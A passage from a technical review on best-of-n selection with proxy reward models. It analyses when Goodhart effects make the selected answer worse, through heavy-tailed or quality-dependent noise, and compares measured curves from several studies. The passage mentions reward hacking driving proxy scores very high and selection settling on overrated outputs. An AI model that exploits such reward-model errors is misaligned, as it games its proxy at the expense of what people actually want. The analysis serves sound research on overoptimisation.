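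The researchers repeated the grid with two other gold distributions. With right-or-wrong answers, 28 of the 54 combinations showed a downturn. With normally distributed gold, only 17 did, probably because an unbounded gold reward can account for more of the high scores. In both cases, normal noise and Student-t noise with 30 degrees of freedom still produced no downturns.

### When gold is heavy-tailed too

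Best-of-n selection returns to random only if gold has a clearly lighter tail than the noise. This always holds when gold is bounded, as it is for correctness, but may not when gold is something like money. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

If gold's tail is heavier than the noise's by the same margin, Theorem 5 applies with gold and noise swapped. As n grows, the average noise of the top-scoring answers then returns to its ordinary level, almost all of the score comes from gold, and the gold gain grows without limit.

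The case in between is two power laws with the same exponent. Let the chance that gold exceeds t be about A/t^ν and the chance that the noise does be about B/t^ν. A large score comes from one large part, so the chance that the score exceeds t is about (A + B)/t^ν, and gold is the large part in a fraction

A/(A + B)

of cases. If gold and noise have distributions of the same shape, A and B are proportional to the ν-th powers of the standard deviations, and the fraction is 1/(1 + (σ_Z/σ_G)^ν). For a noise standard deviation of 4/3, a gold standard deviation of 1 and ν = 3, it is 30%.

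The gold share of about 30% is close to the 36% in the jointly normal case, but the gold reward is spread differently among the top-scoring answers. Under joint normality, every high-scoring answer is moderately good. With equal power laws, about 30% of the highest-scoring answers are superb and the rest are ordinary answers with huge errors. The expected gold reward grows like n^(1/ν), much faster than under any light-tailed distribution, yet most winners at large n are no better than random answers.

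The same reasoning shows why Theorem 5 needs gold's tail to be more than slightly lighter than the noise's. If gold has exponent 3.5 and the noise has exponent 3, the fraction of top scores produced by gold shrinks like 1/√t. But each of those answers has a gold reward of about t, so expected gold still grows like √t. For two power laws, the expected gain disappears only if gold's exponent exceeds the noise's by more than 1.

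Besides normal noise, Kwa and colleagues simulated several kinds of heavy-tailed noise, with gold reward that was either normal or Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom. Gold again had twice the standard deviation of the noise, except under Lévy noise, which has infinite variance. With log-normal noise and with Student-t noise of 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, gold reward rose and then began to decline around n = 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, which had the lightest-tailed Student-t noise and Student-t gold, they put the peak near n = 100,000. Their experiment stopped at n = 65,536, so they predicted the later decline rather than measuring it. With Lévy noise, gold reward never rose clearly above that of a random answer.

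In one of the five declines, the gold is Student-t and the noise is log-normal. Log-normal noise is heavy-tailed, but its tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so the gold has the heavier tail. Expected gold must therefore start to rise again at some n, but that n is far larger than the number of answers anyone could sample, so the decline holds in practice. Behaviour in the limit may be a poor guide to behaviour at the n people use.

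A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same research, asked what happens to expected gold when both variables have heavy tails. A co-author of the post replied that under a KL limit expected gold could be anything, because the limit barely restricts the average of a heavy-tailed variable. The co-author said that if the variables are independent and selection is by threshold, one gets nothing from the variable with the lighter tail and unlimited amounts of the other, unless the tails are very similar. The co-author expected the same for best-of-n.

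The reader thought that the true reward and the error probably both have extremely heavy tails, of similar weight, and concluded that the theory predicts effectively nothing without independence. The author expected the error to have the heavier tail in practice, because proxies often fail in the real world unless people keep correcting them and because reward hacking in reinforcement learning often reaches very high scores. But the author allowed that errors might be smaller than the true reward if the reward model is as capable as the policy and people keep updating it.

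The reader's objection seems right for open-ended goals such as profit, where both tails are hard to know and a small difference in exponents determines the outcome. It is much weaker for most best-of-n selection with language models, because gold there is a correctness check or a rating on a limited scale and cannot have the heavier tail. The independence assumption is more doubtful, and the author called it "pretty unrealistic" in the same exchange.

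### Why a rising curve cannot be extrapolated

A reward model can lose its gain through a rare fault that produces extreme scores, even if its errors are almost always well behaved. Gui and colleagues prove that if the noise is a mixture of a light-tailed component and a power-law component, expected gold returns to average as n grows, however small the power-law share. At extreme scores, almost every answer comes from the power-law component, because the light-tailed one very rarely produces such scores.

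The fault has no visible effect until n is large. Suppose a fraction π of answers are faulty, and compare the reward model with an identical one that has no fault. Let both score the same n answers. If none of the n is faulty, which happens with probability (1 − π)^n, both select the same answer. So the two best-of-n curves differ by at most

1 − (1 − π)^n, which is at most nπ,

times the range of the gold reward. This is the same limit as for a defect in the top fraction of the calibration curve, and it holds whatever the faulty scores look like.

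Suppose that, in the running example with normal noise, one answer in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it a huge score regardless of its quality. If any of the n answers triggers the bug, one of those answers is selected and the expected gain is zero.

| n | Gold gain without the bug | Gold gain with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 0.85 |
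| 100,000 | 2.63 | 0.0001 |

The curve with the bug peaks near n = 900. Detecting the difference at n = 100 by measuring the winners' gold rewards would take more than ten thousand repetitions of best-of-100, because the winner's gold reward has a standard deviation of about 0.8. If the bug were ten times rarer, the curve would peak near n = 6,700.

This is why Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising best-of-n curve beyond the number of answers in the test pool. A curve that closely follows the jointly normal prediction up to n = 100 could keep rising without limit or lose all its gain by n = 100,000. A developer has to examine at least tens of thousands of answers to rule out a fault that affects one in 10,000, whatever statistic they compute. The easier way to check is to look at the gold rewards of the highest-scoring answers in the whole pool, since any faulty answers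 will be at the top.

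## Noise that depends on the true reward

Independent noise can eliminate the whole gain from selection, but it can't make the selected answer worse than a random one. Noise that depends on the gold reward can, even if all its tails are normal, for instance when a reward model scores good answers consistently and bad ones erratically. Noise whose spread changes with gold is more harmful than a plain correlation between noise and gold, which under joint normality only changes the size or sign of the gain.

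### Correlated but jointly normal

If G and Z are jointly normal, then G and P are too, so the earlier regression of gold on proxy still applies. Its slope is now

slope = (Var(G) + Cov(G, Z)) / (Var(G) + Var(Z) + 2·Cov(G, Z)).

The two-feature reward model with the confident tone was an example of this. The table uses the standard deviations from the running example (1 for gold, 4/3 for noise) and varies only the correlation between gold and noise.

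| Correlation of gold and noise | Slope | Gold gain at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.06 |
| −0.5 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.53 | −0.57 |

The gold gain is still a fixed multiple of a_n, so the curve never peaks. It falls from the first extra sample if Cov(G, Z) is below −Var(G), which can't happen when gold has a larger variance than the noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore assume that gold has the larger variance when they prove, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, that expected gold grows without limit.

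A negative correlation between the noise and gold doesn't necessarily make selection worse. The noise in the calibrated score from the jointly normal case has a correlation of −0.8 with gold, but that score selects the same answers as the uncalibrated one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi correctly conclude that positive covariance between gold and noise lowers expected gold when selection keeps every answer above a fixed score. In best-of-n, positive covariance also spreads the proxy scores out, so the winner scores higher. With a gold standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the slope from 0.80 to 0.71 but raises the gold gain from 0.89·a_n to 0.94·a_n. For a given n, more covariance raises the gold gain whenever Cov(G, Z) is above −Var(Z).

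They also prove that the correlation between gold and proxy among answers above a threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises. In the running example, the correlation is 0.6 over all answers and about 0.2 over those that score above 5. Expected gold still rises with the threshold, and they call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. They conclude that when gold and noise both have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. But their proof covers only joint normality, and the conclusion fails without it.

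### Why the widest noise wins at extreme scores

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with gold 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The score is gold plus normal noise with mean zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Moderately high scores favour right answers, and 69% of the answers that score 1.8 are right. At a score of 3.5 the odds are even again, and at a score of 5 only 12% are right, because a wrong answer is much more likely to have a very large error.

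| n | Accuracy of best-of-n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 5 and tends to zero as n grows. If the noise were equally wide for right and wrong answers, accuracy would tend to 100%.

To see why this happens in general, let σ(g) be the standard deviation of the noise at gold level g. An answer with gold g that scores s has noise s − g, and the log-density of that noise is, up to a constant,

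−s²/(2σ(g)²) + s·g/σ(g)² − g²/(2σ(g)²) − log σ(g).

When the noise is equally wide at every gold level, the first term is the same for all of them, and the second term makes high gold more likely. When σ varies, the first term differs between gold levels by an amount that grows like s², while the advantage of high gold grows only like s. Extreme scores therefore come mostly from the gold levels with the widest noise, whether the gold reward there is high or low.

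Gui and colleagues state this as a proposition. They assume that gold reward is bounded, that the noise at each gold level is normal with mean zero, and that σ(g) is continuous with a single maximum at g*, a gold level the model can produce. Then the expected gold reward of best-of-n tends to g* as n grows. If g* is below the average gold reward, enough samples make the selected answer worse on average than a random one. Answers near g* may be rare, but this only delays the effect, because rarity is a constant factor against a difference that grows like exp(c·s²).

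For right-or-wrong answers, they extend the comparison to tails of other shapes. An extreme score most likely comes from whichever group, right or wrong, has the heavier tail. If the tails have the same shape, it most likely comes from the group with the wider spread. The gold reward matters only if the two groups have the same tail shape and the same spread.

The proposition requires the spread to have a maximum. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a family of examples in which it has none. In one example, gold is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and at gold level g the noise exceeds x with probability exp(−g(x² − 1)), for x above 1. At any fixed gold level, this tail is as light as a normal one. But averaged over gold levels, the noise exceeds x with probability 1/x², which is a heavy tail, and the extreme values come from answers with gold close to zero. As m grows, the expected gold of answers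 scoring above m falls like 1/m² towards zero, the worst possible value.

Across the family, gold falls faster as the threshold rises when the noise has a lighter overall tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi stress this surprising pattern, but it disappears if one measures selection by the number of samples instead of the score threshold. In every member of the family, the top-scoring 1/n of answers have an expected gold of about 1/n when n is large.

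### Simulations with noise that widens or narrows

Gui and colleagues tested the proposition with the same gold distribution as in their main grid, uniform between −√3 and √3. They made the standard deviation of the noise proportional to exp(G/√3) in six simulations and to exp(−G/√3) in six others. The correlations again ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. The standard deviation is about 7.4 times as large at one end of the gold range as at the other.

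When the noise was wider for answers with higher gold reward, all six curves were highest at n = 512, the largest n tested. With this noise, the best answers also get most of the very low scores, but this does no harm because best-of-n doesn't select low-scoring answers.

When the noise narrowed as gold rose, four of the six curves turned down:

| Correlation | Peak | Drop from peak to n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
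| 0.5 | n = 4 | 1.94 |
| 0.6 | n = 6 | between 0.60 and 1.94 |
| 0.7 | n = 12 | between 0.60 and 1.94 |
| 0.8 | n = 32 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | none up to n = 512 | no supported drop |

Even a perfect scorer would reach a gold reward of only 1.04 with best-of-4 here. The gold reward drops by 1.94 from n = 4 to n = 512, so at n = 512 it must be about −0.90 or lower, while a random answer averages 0.

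The right-or-wrong example suggests why the curves with high correlations hadn't turned by n = 512. Halving both noise levels, to 0.5 and 0.75, lowers the score at which an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong from 3.5 to 3.1. But about one answer in 125 scores above 3.5 with the original noise, while only one in 87,000 scores above 3.1 with the smaller noise. So with a better reward model, selection goes wrong in the same way, but at a much larger n.

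In the simulation with a correlation of 0.8, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs of answers correctly. Picking the better of a pair is best-of-2, and the argument that best-of-2 beats a random answer under independent noise also works here, since it needs only noise that is symmetric around zero at every gold level. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what happens at n = 512.

The noise multiplied by the gold reward, which gave rising curves in their main grid, is widest at both ends of the gold range. The terms in s² are equal at the two ends, so the terms in s determine which end best-of-n favours, and here they favour the best answers. If the worst possible gold reward were further from zero than the best, the same noise would push best-of-n towards the worst answers.

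With symmetric noise, drawing a second sample never lowers the expected true reward, but it can if the proxy systematically favours bad answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of such a proxy, using a small set of possible outputs, each with a fixed true reward and a fixed proxy reward, so the error depends only on which output the model writes. A random output has an expected true reward of 0.31. With one proxy, best-of-n reaches 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as n grows and selection settles on a single overrated output. The other proxy most overrates an output that the model already writes often, and selecting with it lowers the expected true reward from the start. All rewards in the example are bounded, so neither result depends on tail behaviour.

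### Unbiased noise that stops the gain

When the noise is normal and independent of gold, expected gold grows without limit. It is not enough for the noise to average zero and have a light tail at every gold level, as Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample in a footnote. In their example, gold is standard normal. The noise is normal with variance 4 when gold lies between −1 and 1, and there is no noise otherwise.

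Outside the interval, an answer with a high score t must have a gold reward of t, which has log-density −t²/2. Inside the interval, an answer with gold reward v reaches t if its noise is t − v, which has log-density −(t − v)²/8. For large t, the noisy answers are far more common, so the average gold reward can't keep growing with the score.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected gold as 0, but it is 1. Among the noisy answers that score t, the weight on gold level v is proportional to

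exp(−v²/2 − (t − v)²/8), which is proportional to exp(t·v/4 − 5v²/8).

As t grows, the factor exp(t·v/4) concentrates the weight at the largest v in the interval, which is 1. The same holds when selection keeps all answers above a threshold. The noise is equally wide across the interval, so the s² terms from the previous argument are equal there and selection favors the higher gold reward. If the noise there had a heavy tail, the weights would hardly depend on v, and the limit would be 0, the average gold reward within the interval.

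The counterexample first appeared in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier forum post that grew into the paper. The commenter wrote only that they thought the limit was 0. The correction doesn't affect the footnote's point, because gold stops growing either way. The table compares the counterexample with noise whose variance is 4 at every gold level.

| n | Gold gain, noise only between −1 and 1 | Gold gain, same noise everywhere |
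|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 1.45 |

The first curve peaks at about 0.6 near n = 6, falls to about a third by n = 100, and then rises very slowly towards 1. At a score of 10, which only about one answer in two million exceeds, expected gold is still 0.56. For any practical n, the fall after the peak therefore matters more than the eventual limit of 1.

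The two reward models differ only in that the first makes no errors on the best and worst answers. The first is more accurate overall and performs better at n = 2 and n = 4. From n = 16 on it performs worse, because it never overestimates an excellent answer but can still rate a mediocre one above it. In the forum discussion, the commenter who gave the counterexample concluded that light-tailed noise succeeds "for the wrong reason", since it works only if good answers are overestimated as much as bad ones.

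Moving the noisy interval can make selection worse than picking at random. Suppose the noise has variance 4 when gold is between −2 and −1, and is zero otherwise. By the same calculation, expected gold approaches −1, the upper end of the interval, as the score rises. About one answer in 9,400 scores above 5, and expected gold at a score of 5 is already −1.2. Yet this proxy has a correlation of 0.80 with gold, its error averages zero at every gold level, and every tail is light.

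### Does dependence explain the measured declines?

Gao and colleagues measured gold rewards that rose and then fell as selection became stronger. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of open reward models were consistent with light tails. They expected no decline from independent, light-tailed noise, so they suggest that the errors in real reward models depend on the true reward. They propose that optimising for high error may activate features that the reward model scores highly but that are bad by the true standard.

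They did not test this conjecture, and they list two rival explanations in a footnote. A stronger search might find heavy-tailed scores in the open reward models too, or the reward models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

Light-tailed noise can produce a decline when its spread is larger for bad answers, so the conjecture is possible. But dependence alone does not explain a decline, because correlated, jointly normal rewards never produce a peak, and noise whose spread grows with the true reward gave steadily rising curves. Supporting the conjecture would require showing that, among the highest-scoring answers, bad answers have larger positive errors than good ones. Kwa and colleagues call for research on why high-error answers have low true reward, and suggest trying to build reward models whose errors point in directions unrelated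 to human preferences.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave a reason to expect the harmful kind of dependence, objecting that a proxy is usually accurate in the ordinary situations that motivated it but may be unrelated to the goal, or even opposed to it, elsewhere. For example, an expert judge can normally tell a good research proposal from a bad one, but perhaps not if the proposal contains very clever manipulation. The commenter did not expect such errors to behave like independent random noise.

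The post's writers replied that they had wanted to show that selection can fail even with independent errors, and that they couldn't think of a simple assumption about dependence that would make the result worse than no selection. Gui and colleagues' proposition comes close to such an assumption, since it only requires the reward model's errors to be widest on bad answers.

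## Measured curves with a large reward model as the gold standard

Testing whether a reward model's errors depend on quality requires measuring the quality of thousands of answers to the same prompt. Human raters are too expensive for that, so experimenters use a large reward model's scores instead. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of this kind.

### A 6-billion-parameter gold model

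The answers came from a GPT-3-series model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The researchers labelled 100,000 pairs of these answers, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They left out two smaller proxies, which were barely better than chance.

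Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward of the selected answer first rose with n and then fell. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and fit the gold gain with

gold gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for each proxy. They chose this form from results for n up to 1,000 and report that it accurately predicted those for n up to 60,000. This was a real advance prediction, though a shorter extrapolation than it sounds. Sixty times as many samples only moves d from 2.43 to 3.16.

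The fitted curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold gain is α²/(4β), half of what the α term alone would give. α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak for different sizes. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers instead of one with 1.2 billion, selection helped less, but the gold curve peaked at almost the same divergence.

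The smooth curves average over a lot of variation between prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 the winner was a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would disagree with the gold model's ranking of those two answers. Gao and colleagues list the gap between the gold model and what people want as their main limitation, because their setup measures only how far a proxy departs from its gold model.

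### What β adds to the normal model

When proxy and gold are jointly normal, the gold gain is ρσ_G·a_n. To compare this with the fitted form, we need a_n in terms of d. For every n from 2 to 60,000,

a_n ≈ d(1.27 + 0.026d)

to within 0.01. The running example therefore has α = 0.76 and β = −0.016. The normal model gives an almost straight line in d that bends very slightly upwards, whereas the measured gold curves bend downwards enough to fall.

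The missing ingredient is a bend in the regression of gold on proxy. Let z be the proxy score in standard deviations from its mean, still normally distributed, and suppose that the expected gold reward is

0.6z − 0.1(z² − 1)

instead of 0.6z. The extra term averages zero and is uncorrelated with z, so if gold still has a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with the proxy is still exactly 0.6. Expected gold now peaks at z = 3, a score that about one answer in 740 exceeds. The best-of-n gain is 0.6·a_n minus 0.1 times the average of z² − 1 for the winner.

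| n | d | Straight regression | Bent regression | d(0.85 − 0.185d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

A slight bend in the calibration curve reproduces the fitted form almost exactly, with a peak near n = 500. So β mostly measures how much the curve bends at high scores, which the correlation does not measure. The bend also raises the fitted α from 0.76 to 0.85, which is another reason not to treat α as the effect of random noise alone.

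Independent heavy-tailed noise also makes the gold curve peak, but gives it a different shape. If the fitted form holds, the gold gain divided by d falls in a straight line as d grows. With the Student-t noise of the running example, the ratio is 0.88, 0.78, 0.50, 0.19 and 0.07 at n = 4, 16, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so it falls steeply and then flattens out above zero. The accurate prediction at n = 60,000 is some evidence against this kind of noise, although averaging over prompts whose curves peak at different n could straighten the line.

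The fitted form also differs from the independent-noise model at very large n. It crosses zero at four times the divergence where it peaks and keeps falling, whereas independent noise never makes selection worse than random.

### The researchers' explanation of the decline

Gao and colleagues attribute the α term to ordinary noise in the proxy, using the regression identity for independent noise. They attribute the decline to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, where a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme ones. As selection gets stronger, the selected answers look less like the ones the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

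The researchers found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger, and they interpret this as larger reward models being more robust. They did not test this explanation directly, for instance by checking whether the overrated answers were unusual.

A short upper tail in the proxy's own scores would flatten both curves, but this can explain only a small part of the gold decline. The proxy scores did bend slightly downwards when plotted against d, and Gao and colleagues never found a formula that fitted them well. But when they fitted the same form to the proxy scores, β came out much smaller than for gold.

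The amount of training data had a less regular effect than the size of the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data always helped, but the researchers found no simple formula for how much.

### A limit set by the training data

Aouad and colleagues set out to find that formula. In their theory there is a fixed collection of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A data set contains M comparisons between pairs of answers, and whoever selects an answer sees the comparisons but not the gold rewards. They prove that the expected gold gain is at most

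σ·√(2·min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))).

The KL half is the limit derived in the section on normal scores, which holds for every selection rule. The other half comes from counting the answers in the data set, of which M comparisons involve at most 2M. An answer that appears in none of them has an expected gold reward of μ, whatever the comparisons show, so any gain can come only from answers that do appear. On average, at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew the gold rewards of those answers exactly could gain no more than the expected maximum of about that many normal draws. The extra 1 inside the logarithm allows for choosing an average answer when all the relevant ones are bad.

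If p is 0.01 and there are 30,000 comparisons, the data limit on the gain is 3.58σ. The KL limit reaches that value at about n = 1,600, and further samples raise only the KL limit. With ten times as much data, the data limit rises to 4.17σ, and the KL limit reaches it at about n = 16,000. If the theory holds, the number of samples worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

To show that the upper bound is nearly achievable, the researchers describe a data set that compares every pair among √(2M) answers and so ranks them completely. The gain is then about σ·√(2 log(p√(2M))) when the data half of the bound is the limiting one. Their claim that the two bounds are within a factor of √2 of each other holds only in the limit of large M with p fixed. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the formulas give an upper bound of 4.17σ and a lower bound of 2.02σ, which differ by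 a factor of about two.

In this theory, expected gold reward has an upper limit but never falls as selection gets stronger, because the proxy in the proof is calibrated: each answer's score is its average gold reward given the data. A measured decline therefore requires a proxy that scores some answers higher than the data justify.

### The 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-3.3-Nemotron family as the gold standard. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated the answers, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data covered 1,000 real user prompts, each with 600 answers arranged in 300 pairs. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest data set covered only two prompts.

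They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, computed the best-of-n curve for n up to 8,192, and recorded the curve's highest gold gain. They then fitted a straight line to these peaks against each of four functions of M, using ten proxies per fit. The table shows the share of variance that each line explains (R²). "Noisy" labels are randomly drawn preferences, about a third of which disagree with the exact ones.

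| Proxy | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, the difference is not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the researchers report a significant advantage for √(log M), but the gap in R² is small.

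The experiment could hardly have distinguished peaks that grow linearly with log M from peaks that grow with √(log M). Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range its square root is nearly a straight line. Even if the ten peaks had followed √(log M) perfectly, a line in log M would have had an R² of 0.998. The recorded peaks may also be biased, because for any proxy whose gold curve was still rising at n = 8,192, the recorded peak is the last point measured. That would understate the peaks of the best-trained proxies and make the growth with M look more curved than it is.

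The researchers fitted the height of the peak but not the n at which it occurs, so the prediction about how many samples are worth drawing remains untested. The height followed the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with a rule that reweights answers by the exponential of their score.

Aouad and colleagues also checked whether gold rewards are normal within a prompt. They took four test prompts, chosen without looking at the rewards, and plotted the quantiles of the 8,192 gold scores against those of a normal distribution. The points deviated from a straight line, especially in the tails. All four distributions were skewed towards low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. The scores for a prompt about motivational stories were the most skewed.

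Negative skew usually means that the best answers are closer to the average than they would be under a normal distribution, so even a perfect scorer would gain less than σ_G·a_n. The bent regression above produces a skewness of −0.22 by itself. But negative skew doesn't imply that the best-of-n curve declines, because compressing the upper end of a gold reward that is jointly normal with the proxy leaves the curve rising.

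### How the curve levels off with normal gold

In the theory, the gain can have a ceiling even when gold scores are exactly normal. The correlation between proxy and gold is an average over all answers, almost all of which are ordinary. A finite data set can have enough ordinary answers to teach a proxy to rank them well, but too few excellent ones to teach it to rank those against each other. In the experiment, each training prompt had 600 answers, so most prompts had none from the top 1/8,192 of answers, where best-of-8,192 selects.

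Suppose the proxy in the running example has this defect, so that it ranks answers as before but puts the top 1% by score in random order. The correlation falls from 0.600 to 0.599, a drop no ordinary test would detect.

| n | Gold gain, original proxy | Gold gain, top 1% in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 1.60 |

Once the n answers almost certainly include one from the top 1%, within which the proxy cannot rank answers, the winner is a random member of that group. Its expected gold reward is 0.6 times the group's average proxy score of 2.67 standard deviations, or about 1.6, and drawing more answers does not raise it. If more training data shrank the unranked group to the top 0.1%, this ceiling would rise to about 2.0.

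If the proxy ranks the top answers at random, the curve only levels off. For the curve to fall, the proxy must tend to rank worse answers above better ones at the top. This could happen if unusual answers, which the training data barely cover, sometimes get very high scores.

### Small proxies and little data

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, ran a much smaller version of the experiment. Their gold model was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 9,600 preference examples. The proxies were 1-billion-parameter Pythia models trained on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 of the same examples. The gold reward rose with n and then fell. They report that the decline starts at about n = 32 when training data is limited.

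The rank correlations between these proxies and the gold model were 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 for the three data sizes, with spreads of more than 0.2 around each. Under joint normality, these are equivalent to linear correlations of 0.20, 0.34 and 0.37. Best-of-32 would then gain 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations of gold, and larger n would gain more. The weak correlations therefore explain why the gains are small, but not why they shrink as n grows. If the spreads are differences between prompts, the proxies were probably negatively correlated with gold on a good number of prompts, especially at the smallest data size. This would lower the average curve but, with jointly normal rewards, would not give it a peak.

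Jinnai and colleagues also tested a remedy that adds to each answer's score a term for its average similarity to the other sampled answers, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. With a different, stronger gold model and proxies whose rank correlations with it were 0.32 to 0.40, this beat plain best-of-n in most settings. The result fits the idea that proxies overrate unusual answers, but the similarity term might also help by adding information about quality that a weak proxy lacks.

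### Curves that had not turned by n = 256

In the most recent curves, from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), gold reward does not decline at any n up to 256. Wang, Du and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from three open models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, whose scores correlated at 0.925. They trained proxies from the same three model families on 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons.

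At n = 64, the gain in gold reward was smaller than the gain in proxy reward by 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Both rewards were measured in standard deviations over the same reference set of answers.

Their figures allow a rough test of the normal model. If proxy and gold vary equally within prompts on this scale, the gold gain divided by the proxy gain should equal their correlation ρ, so the share of the proxy gain not matched by gold should be 1 − ρ. Two of their proxies had correlations of 0.71 with gold, which predicts an unmatched share of 29%. At about n = 150, the measured shares were 24%, 28%, 37% and 34% for the four pairings of these proxies with two of the answering models, or 31% on average. The agreement is good but may be partly luck, because the quoted correlation could include differences between prompts that selection cannot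 use.

Wang and colleagues also found that proxies scored answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than the gold reward justified. This barely affected best-of-n, because all of a model's answers got a similar bonus.

| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Training comparisons | Best-of-n gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 billion | 3 million to 3 billion | 90,000 in the main runs | Rises, then falls, for n up to 60,000 |
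| Aouad and colleagues | 70 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 600 to 300,000 | Peak height grows roughly with √(log M) |
| Jinnai and colleagues | 2.8 billion | 1 billion | 1,000 to 4,000 | Rises, then falls, from about n = 32 |
| Wang and colleagues | Two of 8 billion | 1 to 1.7 billion | 5,000 to 80,000 | No decline up to n = 256 |

The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the different shapes to one cause, but the results are consistent with larger proxies and more data moving the peak to larger n. The smallest data sets produced the earliest decline, and every proxy that Wang and colleagues trained in their three main data sizes had more comparisons than any proxy in the Jinnai study. Wang and colleagues also tested a short range of n. The bent regression above does peak, but it is still rising very slightly at n = 256, so a proxy with that defect would have shown no decline in their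 test.

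## Measured tails, and tasks where answers can be checked

A gold curve that rises and then falls could come from heavy-tailed noise or from noise that depends on quality, and the curve alone rarely shows which. To find the cause, researchers have examined the distribution of reward model scores. They have also studied tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer and no larger reward model is needed to approximate true quality.

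### Plots of the score distribution

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling.

They used three tools to judge the upper tail:

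- A normal probability plot sets each score against the value a normal distribution would have at the same rank. Normal scores form a straight line, and a heavier upper tail bends upwards.
- An exponential probability plot does the same for the upper half of the scores, with an exponential distribution as the reference. A curve that bends down is lighter than exponential. One that keeps getting steeper is heavy.
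- The Hill estimator takes the top k scores, divides each of them by the (k+1)-th highest score, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the chance of exceeding t falls like 1/t^ν, the estimate settles near 1/ν over a range of k. For light tails it drifts towards zero as k shrinks.

| Reward model and text | Normal plot | Exponential plot | Hill estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, random tokens | Close to normal | Not reported | Not reported |
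| Starling 7B, random tokens | Heavier than normal | Fits light or heavy tails, with one outlier | About 0.20 over part of the range, unstable elsewhere |
| Starling 7B, text by Llama 7B-chat | Close to normal | Bends down | Never settles |

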